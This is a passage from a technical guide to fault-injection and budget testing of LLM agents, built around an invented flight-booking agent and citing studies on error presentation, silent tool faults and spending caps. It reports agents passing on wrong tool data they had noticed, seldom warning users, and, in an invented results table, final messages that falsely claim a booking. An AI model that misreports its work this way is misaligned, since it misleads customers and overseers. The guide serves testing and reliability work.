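| Seed-1.8 | 46.8 | 19.1 | 20.0 | 20.6 |

MapCoder lost by far the most with every model. It passes work through a fixed series of stages, so a bad reply at one stage can spoil all those after it. The order of the other three systems changed with the model. EvoMAC, for example, lost the least with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the second most with each of the other models. The developers conclude that the systems rank in the same order with every model and that a system's architecture determines its robustness, but their figures support this only for MapCoder.

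These averages include truncated or garbled replies as well as explicit errors. According to the developers, truncated replies did more damage than errors and timeouts. The systems noticed errors and timeouts and retried, but truncated replies looked like valid output.

A fifth system, a single agent with tools, lost only 0.87 points. This doesn't show that single agents are more robust, because the developers tested it on SWE-bench Pro, a different and harder set of tasks, and a system that solves few tasks to begin with has few points to lose.

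### How the error reaches the model

When an error does reach the model, what the model does next depends partly on how the harness presents the error. Woo and colleagues tested this on open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

Normally, the harness returns the error text in place of the tool's reply. In this setup, five of six models with 7 to 35 billion parameters retried the call after a transient error in at most 37% of cases, and one of those five never retried. If the booking agent didn't retry, it would abandon a customer after a failure that one more search would probably have fixed.

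Woo and colleagues compared this arrangement with several others. They added a sentence of guidance for each kind of error, for example saying that the failure is temporary and a retry should succeed. They also tried moving the error into a new message in the user's role, and either kept the failed call in the conversation or deleted it.

To isolate the effect of each arrangement, they stopped right after the error and changed only how it appeared in the conversation. Their software always gave the same output for the same input, so any difference in the next action came from the presentation. Other testers can do the same by saving the booking agent's trajectory up to the failed search, giving the model ten versions of the error and comparing its next calls, without running ten complete bookings. This only shows the next action, so the best versions still need a test in full runs. If the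 model's output varies for the same input, testers also have to repeat each version.

Deleting the failed call often kept models in the Llama family from stopping after an error they couldn't fix, probably because it removed part of the evidence that the call had already failed. Keeping the failed call and adding a new user message avoided this problem, but it wasn't the best arrangement for every model.

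Woo and colleagues then tested that arrangement on complete tasks. On ToolMaze, the benchmark of failing tools from the previous section, it raised the success rate after explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion. It made no measurable difference on 24 tasks from *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*. A harness that identified the exact kind of fault for the model performed even better.

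The guidance specified what to do, so these gains don't show that the models got better at diagnosing errors. The software had to classify each error from its wording, and wrong advice could be worse than none. If it wrongly classified a payment error as temporary, the booking agent might charge the card again.

All of these were open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so the results don't show how much presentation matters for the most capable current models. Even so, they show that an injector must match the form in which the real harness delivers errors, as well as the wording.

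### Faults based on real reports

Most testers choose which faults to inject, and in what proportions, with little evidence about what goes wrong in practice. Iannillo and colleagues based their mixture on public reports. They collected discussions of bugs and proposed changes from 1,774 open-source projects that provide MCP tools, and used a language model to classify 57,240 of these discussions by the type of failure and how long it lasted.

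In the resulting mixture, 71% of the faults are explicit errors, 19% are wrong or malformed content, and 10% are delays or missing replies. Of the same faults, 91% are persistent, 8% are intermittent, and less than 1% are transient.

These shares come from complaints, which are a biased sample of failures. A developer will report a tool that fails every time, but probably not one that fails once and then works. Iannillo and colleagues therefore call their mixture a stress profile. The shares also show only how common each type is among reported failures, not how often tools fail. The booking agent's owner can get better rates from the logs of the real airline and payment services.

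Iannillo and colleagues tested two open models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, in three harnesses. They ran each combination on 25 tasks, three times per condition, for 1,350 runs in total. A language model scored the results from 0 to 10.

With faults, the average task-completion score fell 60%, from 8.08 to 3.23. Yet 88% to 97% of runs still ended normally, depending on the model and harness, compared with 95% to 100% without faults. A tester who monitored only crashes and timeouts would have missed most of the drop. Runs that didn't finish scored 0, but they explain little of it, because the score still fell 57% among runs that finished in both conditions.

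This result is compatible with the high scores from Princeton because the two tests measured different things. The Princeton injector cleared most of its faults before the agent saw them, if it worked as the pseudocode describes. In MCP-Injector's mixture, nine in ten faults stayed until the end of the run, so retrying didn't help. Some tasks probably became impossible, and even an agent that stopped and honestly reported the problem would lose points for completion on those tasks. The 60% drop therefore doesn't measure how badly the agents handled errors. To measure that, a tester would have to separate the tasks that were still possible from those that weren't, as in a tool-removal test.

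In runs with faults, the larger model didn't keep a greater share of its score than the smaller one. It finished 91.1% of those runs, compared with 95.6% for the smaller model, but the 95% interval for the difference includes zero. The harnesses differed in how well they handled faults, which Iannillo and colleagues treat as suggestive evidence that error handling in the harness matters more than model size.

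The results also show that odd behaviour in a faulty run may not be caused by the fault. In 27 of the 450 runs with faults, the agent gave a plausible answer without proper support from its tools. Agents did the same in 21 runs with the inactive injector and 16 runs without any injector, so most of it was their normal behaviour.

### When a tool is only slow

A slow reply can disrupt an agent even when the reply contains no error. During a booking, for example, the customer may leave, a seat hold may expire, or the harness may run out of time.

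Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, measured how a short delay spreads through a group of agents. They calculated:

amplification = extra time for the whole run ÷ injected delay

An amplification of 1 means that a one-second delay makes the run one second longer. The experiment ran 30 programming tasks five times in each condition and added a single one-second delay near the start. The delay affected either the model's first reply or a message from the planning agent to the coding agent.

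In a simple demonstration with two agents, the average amplification was 1.05 for the model's reply and 1.30 for the message. In ChatDev, a system in which several agents design, write and test software by exchanging messages, the averages were 48.1 and 59.2. The medians were only 13.9 and 6.6, so some runs must have become much longer and raised the averages.

Seyedghorban and colleagues interpret this as a small delay cascading through many later steps. Ordinary variation between runs could also explain some of it. The published results don't include how much runtimes varied without a delay, so we can't separate the two effects.

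To estimate the possible error, suppose the difference in runtime between two ordinary runs of the same task has a standard deviation of five minutes. Across 150 independent pairs of runs, the average difference would still have a standard error of about 24 seconds. When the average difference is divided by a one-second delay, this random variation alone could produce an "amplification" of about 24 in either direction.

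A tester can check for this by calculating the amplification as if half of the baseline runs contained a delay. If the result is often 20 or 40, a score of 48 is weak evidence of a real cascade. A longer delay should also make any real cascade easier to see, because the same chance difference changes the score 30 times less with a 30-second delay than with a 1-second delay.

For the booking agent, delays just below and just above an important time limit make a more useful test. If a seat hold expires after ten minutes, the tester can delay the payment service by nine minutes in one set of runs and eleven in another. In the second set, before confirming the booking, the agent should notice that the hold has expired.

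### Measuring recovery

A success rate under faults mixes the number of faults the agent met with how well it handled them. Recording the faults met in each run allows the tester to calculate the recovery rate separately:

recovery rate = runs with a visible fault that end correctly ÷ all runs with a visible fault

In the invented test where the first search fails, the model alone recovered 80% of the time (80 out of 100). The agent also fails 6% of runs without any fault, so the tester should report the 94% success rate without faults alongside the recovery rate. A correct run ends with a booking if the search fault was transient, and with an honest report of the failure if it was persistent.

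The recovery rate can mislead when faults are random, because long runs have more faults and often involve harder tasks. Suppose half of the booking agent's requests are easy, with five calls and a 95% success rate, and the other half are hard, with 20 calls and a 60% success rate. Each call has a 5% chance of a visible fault, and the faults never affect the outcome. The agent still succeeds in only 69% of runs with a fault, compared with 84% of runs without one. Comparing results within each task reduces this bias, as does injecting the fault at a point that every run reaches, such as the first search.

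Two agents with the same recovery rate can differ greatly in how many extra calls they make to recover. The tester can measure this by subtracting the average number of calls in the baseline from the average with faults. If the booking agent normally makes 5 calls and makes 6.2 on average when the first search fails, recovery takes 1.2 extra calls, including the one necessary retry.

Recovery time is the time between the first failed call and the first successful call that does the same job. Runs that never recover have no recovery time, so an average leaves them out and can make a worse agent look faster. An agent that recovers in 5 seconds half the time and otherwise gives up would seem better than one that always recovers in 10 seconds. The share of runs that recover within a fixed time, such as 30 seconds, avoids this problem.

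Finally, the tester should count the retries that couldn't have worked, meaning repeated calls with the same arguments after an error that rules out success, such as a refusal for lack of permission. Counting all repeated use of a tool would include useful work. Woo and colleagues note that *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* found at least three consecutive calls to the same tool in up to 22.2% of runs, but a booking agent might have a good reason to search three dates in a row. The tester should separately count how often the agent gives up after a transient error without retrying, because an agent can eliminate useless retries by never retrying.

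*AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), recommends running fault-injection experiments at least monthly and writing criteria for each type of failure, including how much worse the service may become and how quickly it must recover. For a single search timeout, the booking agent's owner might require a success rate within five percentage points of the baseline, no more than two extra calls and recovery within 30 seconds. For a search that never works, the owner might allow two retries and require the agent to send the customer a clear message, hold no seat and take no money.

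## Does the agent notice when a tool returns wrong or incomplete data?

A silent fault is a tool response that reports success but is wrong, stale or incomplete. Unlike a timeout or a server error, it gives the agent no sign of failure, so the agent can discover it only by checking. The harness's retry code doesn't help, because it runs only after an error. The booking agent could therefore handle every timeout correctly and still book the wrong flight if the search leaves out the cheapest one.

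*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* compared explicit errors with plausible wrong values on the same tasks. Agents treated the tool's response as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error and 58.8% of runs with a plausible wrong value. They also did so in 26.8% of runs with no injected fault, partly because the simulated services produce some errors of their own. Compared with that baseline, an explicit error raised the rate about twice as much as a wrong value did.

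Real services have silent faults too. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested 15 public research databases with slightly mistaken queries. When a query misnamed a filter, 10 of the databases ignored the filter, counted everything and reported success. One of these counts was 691 times too large. Some databases also returned fewer records than the query asked for, or dropped a filter because its value contained a typo. In all, 11 of the 15 had at least one silent fault.

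### Five kinds of silent fault

| Fault | What the flight search returns | How the agent could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated list | Three of the four flights, without the cheapest | The response gives a total of four |
| False empty result | No flights from London to Paris on a Monday | The route is busy, so it can search again without the price limit |
| Stale value | Yesterday's fare of £62, which is now £97 | The response is dated, or the hold tool returns the current fare |
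| Renamed or missing field | A "price" that no longer includes tax, next to a new field called "total_price" | The two amounts differ |
| Contradiction | A flight that leaves London at 13:00 and reaches Paris at 12:10 the same day | Paris is an hour ahead, so the arrival time must be later |

A format check in the harness would catch a missing field, but not yesterday's fare.

The harm a fault does depends on the request. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) warns that a fairly harmless limitation in a tool can become a serious error when the agent treats partial output as complete. For example, a flight missing from the tool's output hardly matters if the customer wants any flight below £120, but it can make the agent's answer wrong if the customer wants the cheapest one. The test should therefore use faults that would make the answer wrong if the agent didn't notice them.

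### The agent must be able to find the fault

Suppose the search should return flights at £62, £88, £95 and £131, and the injector removes the £62 flight. The fault can be made detectable by keeping the stated total at four and putting the missing flight on the next page. An agent that compares the total with the three flights listed can then notice that one is missing and find it.

In an undetectable version, the injector changes the total to three and also removes the flight from every later search. Even a careful agent will book the £88 flight, because it could find the right one only by luck. This version can show how much damage a bad search tool would do, but the result shouldn't count against the agent.

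Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, changed only what the tool returned and left the source data intact, so the agent could detect the faults. In one task, the agent has to find the store with the highest revenue. The tool returns the right amount, $450,000, but attaches it to the wrong store. The agent can catch the error by rereading the original rows, but not by checking whether the amount is plausible. For 119 of the 131 tasks, a script confirmed that the fault changed the conclusion and that the original data could correct it. The booking agent's tester can write a similar script that must find the £62 flight despite the fault, using only the agent's tools.

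How long the fault lasts also matters. If the injector corrupts only the first search, an agent that searches twice will get the right list without suspecting a problem. In one of Tao and Yin's experiments, the tool returned wrong data only once. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 89% of the tasks in one attempt and 100% when it started again and gave its second answer. It solved 90% when the second attempt was instead told to check the first answer against the source data. The plain second attempt did so well at least partly because it could get correct data.

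A separate experiment with 24 tasks varied the data available to the second attempt. All 48 fresh attempts with correct data were right, and none of the 48 were right when the fault affected every name the agent needed.

Some faults become visible only through additional queries. Dip and colleagues check a filter by splitting a count in two:

flights up to £120 + flights above £120 = all flights

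With a working search, this gives 3 + 1 = 4. If the search ignores the price filter, all three counts are 4, and the check fails because 4 + 4 is not 4. This is a metamorphic relation, like those in the order tests. It can miss faults that affect every query equally. For example, if the search always omits the £62 flight, the counts are 2 + 1 = 3, and the check passes.

### How often agents adopt wrong results

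*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models plausible but wrong results from three tools. The web search returned pages rewritten to contain a wrong answer, such as naming a former German chancellor as the current one. A second language model, acting as a sub-agent, returned document summaries with one false claim. A code executor returned altered numbers. Daily AI in Testing Briefing's *Synthetic Tool-Return Fault Injection for AI Agents* (2026) reported the main figures under the paper's earlier title, *Agents Trust Tools Too Much*.

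Among cases in which a tool returned wrong content, the adoption rate is the share in which that content reached the agent's final answer. The override rate is the same share, but only for questions the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
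| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Adoption therefore exceeded one third for every tool. The 68% for web search overstates the agents' carelessness, though, because an agent that doesn't know the answer has little reason to doubt a plausible one. The override rate is a fairer measure by the detectability standard. Trusting a search over memory can still be sensible if the fact may have changed since the model's training, but the override rate was also above 50% for facts that never change. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several answered "Albert II" after reading the altered search results.

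Larger, more recent models did somewhat better. On a subset of the search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted the wrong answer about half the time and had override rates of 33% to 40%.

Testers should deliver the wrong data through the tool itself. Six of the models adopted 40.2% of the wrong calculations when the code executor returned them, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same numbers in the request. The two set-ups also differed in other ways, such as the agent's access to tools, so the source of the numbers may not explain the whole gap.

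### Faults in the rest of the agent's input

Agents also receive wrong or incomplete information from sources other than tool results. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, altered four parts of the input:

- the user's request;
- the procedures the agent should follow;
- the context carried over from earlier conversation;
- the tool contract, meaning the description of the tools and their arguments.

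Each of the four parts was altered in three ways, by removing needed information, adding irrelevant information or making something incorrect, for 12 combinations in total. A separate language model reviewed every altered task and rejected any that the agent could no longer solve. The agent had to be able to detect or repair incorrect information during the run.

Ten models attempted 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, once unchanged and once with each of the 12 alterations. On APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and legal work, the average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0, a relative loss of 21.8%. On Toolathlon, which involves work across several software applications, it fell from 25.0 to 18.4, a loss of 26.4%. On APEX-Agents, altered procedures lowered scores the most, while on Toolathlon, information missing from the user's request did.

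The losses on APEX-Agents ranged from 2.5% for Kimi-K3 to 46.6% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Comparisons between individual models are uncertain because each model had only one unaltered run per task. GLM-5.2's loss of 55.6% on Toolathlon, for example, is measured against just four successes.

In one altered task, the agent had to calculate how much value an acquisition would add. The alteration removed the buyer's valuation multiple, 17.1, from the notes of an earlier conversation, but the number still appeared twice in a slide deck the agent could open. The correct calculation was (17.1 − 4.5) × 466, or about $5,872 million. The agent searched the deck only for the earnings figure and didn't ask the user for the missing multiple. It calculated 4.5 × 466 and reported $2,097 million.

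Xu and colleagues also read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after solving the original. In 27 of them, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong. In two, it expressed a passing doubt, and in the remaining one it identified a problem but gave up without asking the user or rechecking the source. The most common first error, in 13 runs, was to accept a corrupted value and carry it forward. The agent never suspected that someone had altered its input.

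This audit covers one model and only its failures, so it can't show how often agents notice a problem and recover. Some of the 30 failures may also have been unrelated to the alterations. An agent that solves a task half the time will pass the first run and fail the second in a quarter of all pairs of runs, even if nothing changes between them.

*AgentPerturb* tested false tool descriptions, a silent fault because the tool still runs without an error. With the model Hunyuan-3-High, they reduced success by 21.1 percentage points, compared with 5.3 points for removing a tool and 4.3 for adding a fake one. Each figure rests on only about 20 altered tasks. *AgentPerturb* didn't corrupt the results that tools return during a run.

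### Unnoticed, passed on or acted on

An agent that gives a wrong final answer may have missed the fault, or noticed it and carried on. These failures need different fixes, so the tester has to read the trajectory as well as the final state.

If the agent didn't notice the faulty data, the trajectory shows no doubt and no additional check. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) calls this "silent ingestion", because the agent accepts the data when it first receives it. The most reliable remedy is to validate the data in the harness. For the booking agent, a few lines of code can compare the number of flights returned with the stated total, reject old fares and request the next page.

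More specific instructions can also help if the fault is visible in the response. On ToolMaze, Zhu and colleagues made tools return data with missing fields, internal contradictions or impossible dates. Their failure-aware prompt told agents to check that fields were present and values made sense. When the fault affected only the first call, the prompt raised Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's success rate from about 7% to 43%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from about 6% to 28%. Both rates were still well below the more than 70% that each model achieved with working tools.

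General advice to check results had little effect in two other experiments. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, which tried it on one pair of models, it didn't improve detection. In tests by Dip and colleagues, a checklist reduced wrong answers only from 74.0% to 72.3%. The faults in those tests weren't visible in the tool's response, so reading it more carefully couldn't help.

Sometimes an agent notices the problem and passes the wrong data on anyway. Yang and colleagues read the reasoning of two Qwen models in runs where the models had adopted a wrong calculation. The models mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of these runs and wrote down the correct value in 64% to 73% of them. Across all models, when a final answer repeated wrong search results or calculations, it included a warning to the user only 4.2% of the time.

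Better detection won't fix this, since the agent has already detected the fault. Dip and colleagues tested what does, using seven open models that had to count catalogue records. A fault in the catalogue's filters made the counts wrong, and the harness detected it with the splitting check described earlier:

| Response to a failed check | Wrong answers with faults | Correct answers without faults |
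|---|---|---|
| None, because there is no check | 74.0% | 84.9% |
| The agent receives a warning | 70.1% | 86.3% |
| The agent receives a warning and may answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 83.5% |
| The harness withholds the count | 1.7% | 84.9% |

The warning alone reduced the agents' stated confidence but barely changed their answers. Withholding the count worked for every model. Allowing the agents to give no number also helped a lot on average, but the share of wrong answers still ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model.

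The harness prevented wrong answers mostly by making the agent give no answer, so it didn't restore the service. The booking agent would tell the customer that it can't confirm which flight is cheapest. That is better than a wrong booking, but the owner still has to repair the search tool or add another one.

Ideally, the agent notices the fault and fetches the missing data, uses another source, or stops and reports the problem. Checking doesn't guarantee this, because the check can return bad data too. Tao and Yin let the fault recur in 1,572 runs, and in 101 of them the agent checked and still adopted the wrong answer. In 78 of those, every relevant check had also returned corrupted data, so it would be unfair to count all 101 as poor judgement.

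It can be hard to tell whether an agent noticed that a result was wrong or incomplete. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* first tried to separate agents that didn't react, acknowledged the problem or explained it away, but a human reader and the judging model often disagreed. They agreed on 85.9% of cases when they only had to decide whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Some providers also publish only summaries of a model's reasoning, which may leave out doubts expressed in the full text. Testers can get evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's wording by counting additional searches and comparing the number with fault-free runs.

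### False alarms

As in the tool-removal tests, the tester also needs fault-free runs to catch an agent that distrusts every result. Some of these runs should contain surprising but correct data, such as an empty list when no flight is within the customer's limit. Flights from Tokyo to Los Angeles are another example. They normally land at an earlier local time on the same date, so a rule that a flight can't arrive before it leaves would wrongly reject them, even though it works for London to Paris.

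When Dip and colleagues showed a judging model the results of their additional queries, it flagged 82.4% of the runs with faults and 13.9% of those without. Suppose the booking agent's owner used a judge with these rates, and 100 of 10,000 searches were faulty. The judge would flag about 82 faulty searches and 1,376 good ones, so about one flag in 18 would be correct.

Rules learned from past responses performed worse on this task, flagging 3.5% of the runs with faults and 6.2% of the clean ones. The splitting check can't raise a false alarm if the data stays the same between queries, but flight availability changes constantly. If a flight sells out between two counts, the numbers won't add up even though the search works. Dip and colleagues' harness repeats a failed call once before withholding its result, which should prevent some of these false alarms.

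Instructions to be sceptical can also make agents reject correct data. When Yang and colleagues told six models to compare tool results with their own knowledge, the models adopted wrong search results less often (67.6%, down from 75.4%), but their accuracy with correct results also fell, from 94.2% to 90.9%. Telling the models to resolve conflicts by making more tool calls reduced adoption of wrong results less, to 70.0%, but left accuracy unchanged.

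Checking also takes time. Tao and Yin's most thorough procedure, two attempts with a checklist, averaged 40 seconds per task, compared with 17 seconds for a single attempt. It may make sense for the booking agent to check the fare and the number of flights once, just before charging the card, because a mistake becomes expensive then.

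## What happens when the budget runs out?

Every retry and additional check uses calls, tokens and time, and most harnesses limit at least one of these. An agent that reaches its limit may have to stop before finishing the task. If the booking agent stops after charging the card but before confirming the booking, the customer has paid but has no confirmed booking.

A budget test runs the same task under several limits to check whether the agent plans its work to fit the limit and whether the harness enforces it. These need separate tests, because a harness can enforce a limit correctly even when the agent plans badly, and if the agent always stays within the limit, the test won't reveal a harness that fails to enforce it.

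### Six kinds of budget

| Budget | What it limits | What usually happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Turns of the loop | The harness starts no further turn |
| Tokens | Text the model reads and writes during the whole run | The run stops, or the model's last reply breaks off in the middle |
| Context window | Text the model can process at once | The harness drops or summarises earlier text, or the provider rejects the request |
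| Money | The price of the model's work, and sometimes of paid tools | The harness or a proxy refuses the next call to the model |
| Time | Minutes from start to finish | The harness ends the run, perhaps while a tool is still working |
| Calls to a rate-limited tool | Uses of that tool | The tool refuses further calls, but the others still work |

Limiting one of these does not control the others. Harnesses usually resend the whole conversation to the model at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads 55,000 tokens in a 10-step run and 210,000 in a 20-step run, so doubling the steps nearly quadruples the tokens. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) tested using a step limit in place of a spending cap. With a cap of about half a US cent, the worst overshoot was 1,395% of the cap.

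A token limit also needs a rule for counting tokens. *Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) counts each token the model writes as two and each token of cached input (text the provider has recently processed and charges less for) as a tenth. By this rule, a reply of 1,000 tokens to a cached conversation of 50,000 tokens uses 7,000 units of budget, although the model handled 51,000 tokens. Some models also write reasoning that the provider charges for but doesn't return. According to Khan, this can amount to 5 to 50 times the visible text, so a harness that counts only the visible text will badly underestimate the cost.

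*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes internal budgets, which the agent uses up by computing, from external budgets, which it uses up by acting in the outside world. The customer's £120 is an external budget, and an agent that exceeds it has broken an instruction. Tokens are an internal budget, and running out of them leaves the task unfinished. The sweep below covers internal budgets.

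### Four ways to reach the limit

The simplest way to enforce a limit is a hard stop, where the harness ends the run immediately. The agent can't write a last message, so the customer learns only what the harness reports. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a Python library that controls which tools an agent may use at each stage of a task. The library ends every run with a status, such as "done", "out_of_budget" or "max_turns". The status is useful to an engineer, but the customer can't tell from "out_of_budget" whether the airline has their money. The library also checks in advance that every stage can lead to a proper ending, such as a refund granted or denied, but this check doesn't cover the budget, which can run out at any stage.

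Alternatively, the harness can block further calls but let the model write a final message. For example, in *R³-Bench*, a test of shared budgets described below, once the agent has used up its actions, the harness blocks further problem-solving but still lets the agent submit the answers it has.

When the context window fills up, many harnesses silently remove the oldest text. The run continues, and its final status doesn't show that text is missing. For the booking agent, the oldest text is the customer's request, including the £120 limit. A tester can check for this by making the cheapest flight £131 and padding the search results with long fare conditions until the harness removes the request. An agent that no longer has the price limit will book the flight. In another version of the test, the harness removes the record of the charge, and the oracle checks whether the agent charges the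 card again.

Khan quotes a maintainer of an agent framework who decided against truncating earlier steps because "that would introduce silent errors". But if the agent keeps everything, each step uses more tokens than the last, until the conversation no longer fits in the context window.

The least harmful way to end a run is to warn the agent before it reaches the limit, provided it has enough budget left to act on the warning. For the booking agent, the harness could block the card charge unless at least two calls would remain afterward, one to confirm the booking and one to refund the customer if the confirmation fails. If the warning comes after the charge, with no calls left, the agent can only describe the problem.

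### The budget sweep

A budget sweep measures how an agent's results change as the limit gets tighter:

1. Run the task many times without a limit and record what each run uses.
2. Find the median consumption of the successful runs.
3. Rerun the task with the limit at 25, 50, 75, 100 and 150% of that median.
4. At each level, show the agent its total and remaining budget in half of the runs, and hide the limit in the other half.
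5. Score the final state, the last message and the amount spent.

*R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma et al., 2026) also sets limits at 20% and 80% of the tokens each model uses on average without a budget. Some models naturally write much more than others, and the same absolute limit would put more pressure on them. But with relative limits, an agent that uses ten times as many tokens as its competitor gets ten times the budget, so a buyer needs the absolute figures as well.

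Wang and colleagues had to leave out baseline runs that hit a safety cap. This makes the baseline's average usage too low, because those runs used the most. Testers who do the same should report how many runs they left out.

A tester can predict the effect of a hidden hard stop from the baseline runs, because an agent that doesn't know about the limit behaves as it would without one until the run ends. The tester cuts the baseline trajectories at the limit and counts how many had already succeeded. If the agent succeeds in 90% of unlimited runs and the limit is the median usage of the successful ones, about 45% of runs will succeed, because only half of the successful runs finish within the limit. If real runs differ clearly from this prediction, that suggests a fault in the harness. If the harness refuses calls instead of stopping the run, the tester needs new runs, because the agent can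 react to the refusal.

With the limit shown, the same agent might plan around it, for example by skipping a second search, and succeed in 65% of runs. The 20 additional points come from that planning. Showing a limit can also make the agent do worse. A limit at 150% of the median should rarely matter, so if the agent does worse when it can see that limit, seeing it is probably making the agent rush or give up early.

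In another condition, testers tell the agent its limit but don't enforce it. This shows whether the agent keeps to a budget without being forced to, and what it could have achieved with a larger one.

### The stop between charge and confirmation

The booking agent normally makes five tool calls, not counting its final message, so the levels of the sweep come to 1.25, 2.5, 3.75, 5 and 7.5 calls, which round down to limits of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7. This skips a limit of 4, which has a different consequence from the others, so it is better to test every whole number for such a short task.

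| Limit | Last call in the usual order | State if the agent ignores the limit | Best result if the agent knows the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search | Nothing booked | Report the flight and say that it isn't booked |
| 2 | Hold | A seat on hold | Search, then stop and report |
| 3 | Charge | The customer has paid but has no booking | Search, then stop and report |
| 4 | Confirm | Booked, but no email | Book, and show the itinerary in the final message |
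| 5 | Email | Complete | Complete |
| 7 | Email | Complete, with two calls to spare | Complete, even after one or two failed calls |

With three calls, no agent can finish the booking. Suppose the harness refuses the fourth call and then allows a final message, and the tester runs the task 100 times in each condition. These invented results show what the tester should record:

| Result with a limit of three calls | Limit shown | Limit hidden |
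|---|---|---|
| Correct booking | 0 | 0 |
| Agent stops before the hold and reports the flight | 74 | 0 |
| Seat on hold, card not charged | 8 | 5 |
| Card charged, no booking | 18 | 95 |
| Final message claims that the flight is booked | 3 | 12 |
| Calls made beyond the limit | 0 | 0 |

The success rate is zero in both columns, so it doesn't measure what matters most here, which is how many customers were charged without getting a booking. The agent left 18 customers in that position when it could see the limit and 95 when it couldn't.

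The agent is not to blame for most of those 95, because it had no way to know that its calls would run out. They measure the danger of the limit itself, which the owner should fix in the harness, for instance by having it block a charge when too few calls remain to confirm it. The false claims in both columns are the agent's fault, because it had received the refusal before it wrote its last message. The next section covers how the next run should deal with an unfinished charge.

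The tester needs to set a rule for scoring partial output in advance. For the booking agent, a correct flight and fare count as useful, because the customer can book the flight without the agent. Sonthalia and colleagues replace each missing answer with an uninformative one, such as a random label, and then score the whole file as usual. An agent that delivers half of the answers gets credit for them, and one that delivers nothing scores the same as one that guesses. This works for labelling data, but not for bookings, where a run that stops halfway can score worse than one that never started.

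Overrun is the amount used beyond the limit, divided by the limit. The tester should report the largest overrun as well as the average, because a single run can use more than all the others combined.

### Testing the limit without the agent

A language model is an awkward instrument for testing a spending cap, because the tester can't control what it spends. It is easier to replace the model with a short script that makes fixed calls at known prices. The harness should then behave as follows:

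| What the script does | What the harness should do |
|---|---|
| Makes a call that costs more than the remaining balance | Refuse it beforehand |
| Starts three sub-agents at the same moment | Charge all three to one balance |
| Gives a sub-agent a negative allowance | Reject it |
| Uses up its money while it still has tokens | Stop |
| Runs a program that calls the model 1,000 times | Count every call |
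| Reports half of what the calls really cost | Reveal the difference when someone compares its log with the bill |

Many harnesses fail the first of these tests because a proxy that passes requests to the model often gets the price of a call only when the reply comes back. Suppose the cap is $1.00 and the agent has spent $0.97. The proxy allows the next call because spending is still under the cap. That call costs $0.12, which brings the total to $1.09, and the proxy refuses only the call after that. The overrun can be nearly the full price of a call, and late calls tend to be the most expensive because the conversation is longest by then.

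Khan tested five common set-ups on an agent stuck in a retry loop, with a cap of two US cents. Two of them added up the cost after each call, and three only limited the number of steps. All five exceeded the cap in all 30 runs. Khan's own program never exceeded it. Before each call, the program sets aside the highest likely cost, and it blocks the call if the balance is too small. The model ran at temperature 0, so the 30 runs were nearly identical, and Khan warns against treating them as independent results. They show how the mechanisms work, which doesn't require many runs.

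Setting money aside can also make the program reject work that the budget would have covered, because Khan's default estimate reserves four to six times what calls actually cost. In a trial with 40 small tasks and a cap of five cents, the program rejected 18 tasks and left about a fifth of the money unspent. Testers should therefore record unused budget as well as overruns.

Sub-agents that run at the same time can exceed a budget cap even if the harness checks the balance before every call. In another of Khan's experiments, three sub-agents shared a budget of 60 units, and each needed a call that used 23. In every run, all three checked the balance before any of them had recorded its usage, so they all made their calls and together used 69 units. When the harness let only one sub-agent at a time check the balance and reserve its share, the total stayed below 60.

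Code that enforces budgets can contain ordinary bugs. Sikaroudi reports two in version 0.0.3 of the Concordat library, both fixed in version 0.0.4. The first was in the feature that lets an agent pass part of its budget to another agent. It accepted negative amounts, so an agent with 10 calls could hand over minus 5 and end up with 15. The second was that the part of the library that runs the agents ignored an exhausted dollar budget. A script would have found either bug in seconds, but a well-behaved model might never have triggered them.

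Khan also collected 63 confirmed reports of agents that overspent, from 21 open-source projects between 2023 and 2026. One user lost about $2,150. Another spent $235 in four days on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which Khan attributes to the agent repeatedly compacting its conversation in a loop. In a wider set of 110 entries, which includes requests for missing budget features, retry loops were the largest group, with 27. Two people who sorted the entries by cause agreed only moderately, so these groups are rough.

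The catalogue can't show how often agents overspend, because Khan searched for projects and complaints using words such as "budget" and "runaway", and people don't file complaints when a cap works. It does show that the same problems recur in projects that different people built independently.

Even a correct program depends on the provider's usage figures. Khan simulated a provider that reports half of the true usage. The program exceeded its cap in 666 of 1,000 sessions, and its own records showed no sign of trouble. The average overshoot across the condition was 13.9%. The remedy is to compare the harness's total with the provider's bill regularly.

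### Can agents predict what they will need?

Showing an agent its remaining budget helps only if the agent can estimate how much the remaining work will use. Lin and colleagues tested this with five models in four environments: a box-pushing puzzle, web-style research questions, software repairs and a simulated warehouse. They first recorded each run without enforcing a budget. Then they replayed the run and, at each turn, asked the same model either to estimate a range for how much more it would use or to say that it could no longer finish the task within the budget.

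For successful runs, a range scores zero if it misses the true remaining cost. Otherwise, its score is:

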